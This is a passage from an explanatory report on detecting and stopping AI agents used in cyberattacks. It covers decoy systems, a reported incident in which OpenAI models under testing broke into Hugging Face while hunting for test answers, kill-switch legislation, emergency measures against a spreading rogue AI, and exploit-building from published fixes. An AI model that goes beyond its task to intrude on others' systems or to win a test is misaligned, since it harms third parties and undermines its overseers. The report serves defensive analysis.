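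Payments are also hard to interpret. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens a day for about $75, which wouldn't stand out among a cloud company's bills.

The specialists disagreed about whether to look for signs of AI. A machine learning engineer suggested compiling a list of agents' habits, such as the cloud companies they choose by default or the misplaced emojis they leave in routine system messages. A software engineer thought trying to distinguish agents from people would be futile, because both use the same devices and connections, and recommended the same security measures against both. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that lists of known attack patterns compiled by people had worked better.

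Bollinger and colleagues think that what an agent produces is a better clue than its timing. One sign is a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack that shows the skill of government hackers but has a target of little value. This sign may be useful for now, but it will become less so as skilled agents become cheap enough for ordinary criminals.

#### Systems that run entirely on local hardware

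Bollinger and colleagues found that an agent running entirely on its operator's computer leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. The computer may keep detailed records, but investigators can't read them without access to it. When the agent goes online, it can use the same connection and web protocols as a person with a browser.

Download counts show how common altered models are but not who intends to misuse them. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of altered models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Researchers and hobbyists probably account for many of those downloads. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

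A local agent still has to contact its victims, so a victim's report may be the only outside evidence that it exists. The victim must first notice the attack and choose to report it. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but Bollinger and colleagues found no arrangement that commits governments or companies to investigate them.

### Decoy systems

A decoy is a computer that looks valuable to an attacker but has no real users, so anyone who tries to break in is probably hostile or a security researcher. This avoids most of the false alarms that make traffic hard to monitor.

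Decoys can also help distinguish AI agents from people. Reworr and Volkov put text in their decoy that an agent would tend to obey and a person would ignore, and measured how quickly each visitor responded. Symantec didn't need such a test, because the attacker's software sent the agent's instructions to the decoy.

A public decoy is unlikely to catch an attacker who has already chosen a victim. An organisation can prepare for such an attacker by placing false passwords among its real files. No employee has a reason to use them, so an attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of an intruder. An agent that tries every password it finds would be especially likely to be detected this way, although a more capable agent might recognise which passwords are false.

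A decoy reveals an attack but may not identify the attacker, who could be connecting through another victim's computer. Shutting that computer down would not stop an attacker who controls others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several passwords and keys, and moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from harmless ones. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

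Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests, which contained the attacker's real commands. The filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own servers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen passwords from reaching another company.

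When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and that the models broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day it linked the attack to its models. It then told Hugging Face and made the link public on 21 July.

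*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the case to show how hard it is to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the test that produced it, but neither set was enough on its own. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. Human attackers are also hard to trace, but agents act faster and across more systems, and may do harm that no operator intended.

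Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so this was not an attacker-operated system. OpenAI was willing to identify itself, stop the tests and lock away the weights of the main model involved, whereas a criminal who had launched the same attack from a rented server would have done none of this. Hugging Face didn't need to know who was responsible to protect itself. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI made contact.

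Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers can also approve defenders in advance. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. Such programmes should help organisations that apply early, but those that first learn of them during an attack may have to wait for approval.

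### Who can stop an attacker's system?

No single organisation can stop every attacker's system, but several have some control over what these systems need. Each measure they can take has a different weakness.

| Measure | Who can take it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Close an account with a model provider | The provider | Downloaded weights, or another stolen account |
| Check the identity of cloud customers | Cloud companies, or governments that require checks | Stolen identities, hijacked machines and companies that don't check |
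| Track advanced chips | Chipmakers and governments | Smuggling, chips already sold and models that need few chips |
| Seize servers | Police, usually with a court's approval | Servers in uncooperative countries and copies elsewhere |
| Disconnect part of a network | The network's owner, internet companies or a government | Copies outside that part, and the harm to ordinary users |

#### Accounts and kill switches

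Closing an account doesn't stop an operator who has downloaded a model's weights, and attackers are interested in models they can download. In June 2026, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

A proposed American law has the same limit, because it would not give anyone a way to shut down a copy of an AI system running on an attacker's computer. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which they cited as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to restrict their systems. That could help if another company's test went wrong.

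#### Cloud companies and chips

When a cloud company shuts down an attacker's machine, it can also preserve the machine's records for the police. But finding that machine among all the ordinary ones is difficult.

Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to rent machines anonymously or return under another name after a ban. They are most practical for large rentals, because a customer who wants thousands of processors is unusual enough to justify a thorough check. An attacker would need that many to run a very large number of capable agents, but a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 needs only five processors, and a smaller model needs one. Checking every customer who rents so few would burden many students and small businesses, and attackers could still use machines stolen from verified customers.

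Governments could also track chips. They could require sellers to report shipments, inspect data centres to confirm that the chips are still there, or ask manufacturers to add features that verify a chip's location. This would be most useful against governments and well-funded groups that want to train models or run agents on a large scale. It would do little about the home computers and older processors that can run smaller models, and smugglers have already got restricted Nvidia chips past export controls.

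#### Police and international action

One police raid might stop a system that runs on a single computer in someone's home. A raid would be much less effective against an agent that had spread to machines in several countries, particularly if the agent could make a new copy in under an hour, as in Palisade's experiment. The police would need hosting companies and foreign governments to help before the remaining copies replaced the ones already removed.

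A government also has to decide what kind of attack it faces. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Over four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI system acting alone or someone else. For example, negotiation or retaliation might influence a government but would be useless if no one controlled the agents.

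Many participants in the exercise thought current capabilities would be insufficient to respond to such an attack. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared in advance. An exercise can't show how a real attack would unfold, and this one assumed that the agents had already spread widely. But it did identify decisions that officials would have little time to make during an attack.

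*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conclusions from more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and other organisations, who helped to rank possible projects. They ranked systems for sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and plans for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance. Such a strategy might prevent some thefts of weights but would not recover a stolen copy.

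Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from several of the recommendations. But the case for sharing information about incidents doesn't depend on their judgement. Explaining the July attack required both Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records, and a criminal's activity may be spread across a model provider, a hosting company and several victims.

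### Emergency measures

If an AI system spread so widely that ordinary measures failed, governments might consider disrupting the infrastructure it used. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists measures such as isolating or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power and coordinating an international response. It also discusses shutting down power and production, which would cause catastrophic damage, if the alternative threatened human survival.

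In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), also at RAND, examined three measures that the United States might be able to take on its own at short notice. The paper assumed an AI system that was spreading around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so affecting a tenth of it would take

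(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Their electromagnetic pulses might still fail to disable their main targets, because a building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the field inside it tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could also disable the power grid that people would need to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

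A global internet shutdown would avoid that danger, but it would be very hard to achieve. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic, the directory that translates website names into addresses, or the physical cables. The internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so some connections would probably survive. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they rely on.

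The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the hostile system or compete with it for computing power. This is more precise in principle, but nobody knows whether it would work, and the defenders might lose control of their own programs. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a situation and planning for it together in advance.

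These measures are even less suitable for most attackers' systems. Using them to stop a fraud or ransomware agent would cause enormous harm and might not stop it permanently. An operator could keep the weights on a disconnected disk and restart the agent once power and communications returned. Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be a much more realistic response to an agent running there.

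### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Defenders can make attacks fail without finding the system behind them. They can use the strongest closed models to find and repair software flaws while attackers are still limited to weaker models. Open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed models in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, and defenders can use that time to make repairs.

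Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they can look for flaws in important software before models with similar abilities become widely available. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the clearest results from early access. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 model had helped it fix 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous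 14 months.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement both to more capable models and to much better methods for directing them and filtering out false results. Firefox also has a skilled security team that can check a model's findings and fix the flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone might receive hundreds of reports and have no time to deal with them.

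There was little time for repairs in this case, because GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-building test less than five months later. *a year to fix security*, a post on jyn.dev written by a software developer after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, argued that Project Glasswing was running out of time. The developer thought that AI had made it possible to find and fix flaws across the industry, and that the hard part would be getting the fixes to everyone who needed them.

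#### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a security fix, then attack people who haven't installed the update. This used to take scarce expertise, but AI models can now do much of the work.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and it built working exploits from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that code. Anthropic's public models also produced exploits when the company turned off their safeguards, but fewer.

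In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that attackers could use an open-weight model to build exploits from published fixes. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive it. GLM-5.3 built exploits from such fixes for roughly $1,000 each, and they worked on six Firefox releases covering 17 September to 26 October. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, states that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to develop.

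If a fix reached users a week after it became public, an attacker who needed 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would have five to six and a half days to use it. Even users who installed every update immediately would be vulnerable during that time. Those who delayed would be vulnerable for longer, and some never update.

Epoch AI told Mozilla about the problem before publishing, and Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed a previously undisclosed flaw that all of the attacks had relied on. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed. This suggests that a well-defended program can still be much more expensive to attack, although a better model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed.

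Software companies can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of security flaws private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but this protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix's code. Companies could also keep the code for important fixes private until the update is ready, though this is difficult for projects that rely on public review. Faster updates also carry risks, because a rushed fix can break something else, and a hospital may need to test an update before installing it on medical equipment.

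#### Limiting the damage

Organisations can also prepare for attacks that get past their repairs. After the attack on Hugging Face, the SANS Internet Storm Center recommended familiar precautions in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Each program should have access only to what it needs, and passwords and keys should expire quickly. Staff should also monitor the accounts programs use to communicate with each other, because attackers can use them to move through a network.

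These measures don't depend on identifying the attacker or knowing about a flaw in advance. A stolen key that expires after an hour is of little use to an agent that finds it the next day. However, an agent may find and use the key within minutes, so an organisation also needs alarms and automatic responses that work that fast.

### Resilience outside computing

Some harms that AI systems could contribute to would happen outside computers, and the best defences against them would also be outside computers. One example is DNA order screening, in which suppliers check for dangerous sequences and confirm the customer's identity. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

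Screening DNA orders is much less effective if some suppliers don't take part. Even if nine out of ten suppliers screened their orders, a determined attacker could look for the one that didn't. Governments could close that gap by requiring screening everywhere DNA is sold, but they would have to cooperate. Suppliers would also need to update their checks as scientists learned which sequences were dangerous.

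Generous and colleagues compare broader preparation to civil defence, the shelters and emergency plans governments created to protect the public during the nuclear era. If many people gained the ability to make chemical or biological weapons, a government could pay for rapid countermeasures and distribute them around the country. Even if no attack came, treatments, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks would be useful against natural diseases.

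Generous and colleagues don't think they have found a satisfactory answer to threats that so many people could create. They doubt that governments can deny people access to the knowledge in AI models, because safeguards are easy to defeat and no country controls what others release. That makes resilience more important, but it also means a country could have to prepare for many different attacks at once on a limited budget.

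Similar preparation can reduce the damage from attacks on infrastructure. A water company whose staff can operate its pumps by hand may be able to keep supplying people while it repairs its computers. Hospitals can keep offline copies of important records, and power companies can share spare equipment. An attacker who disabled many organisations at once would strain these arrangements, so governments need to plan for simultaneous local failures.

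### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Mozilla argues that AI will eventually favour defenders in software. Attackers have long had an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in everything that defenders have to protect. A skilled attacker could spend months looking for a flaw that automatic tools had missed. Mozilla reasons that if AI makes all such flaws easy to find, its engineers can find and repair them first, and the attacker's patience will be less of an advantage. Mozilla reports that it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover but the AI model Mythos Preview can't.

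The argument depends on defenders repairing nearly everything. Suppose they have fixed a share f of the flaws that attackers are able to find, and an attacker finds k of those flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is about

1 − f^k

If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws and an attacker finds ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one still works. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Repairs therefore make the biggest difference when they are almost complete. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, and repairs don't protect a device whose owner never installs updates.

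People also disagree about open-weight models, because both attackers and defenders can use them. After the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia announced an alliance to promote open AI tools for security. Help Net Security reports that Nvidia believes defenders respond more slowly when they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced models themselves. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

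Amodei agreed that open-weight models without dangerous abilities benefit the public, but rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attack is much easier than defence, and argued that rigorous tests before release should settle the question for each model. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in its position, as Anthropic does in its own.

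The Hugging Face case supports Nvidia's argument that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but it doesn't show that they need every capable model to be public. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack, but a provider could also have given Hugging Face's investigators a hosted model with fewer restrictions. Epoch AI's experiment shows how an open-weight model can help attackers in the days before a fix reaches users.

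Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what a model finds. A browser maker can send a repair to hundreds of millions of people within days, so making flaws easier to find could make browsers safer than ever. The owner of an old industrial machine may have to wait years for a replacement. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because a vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and giving it to people takes more time.
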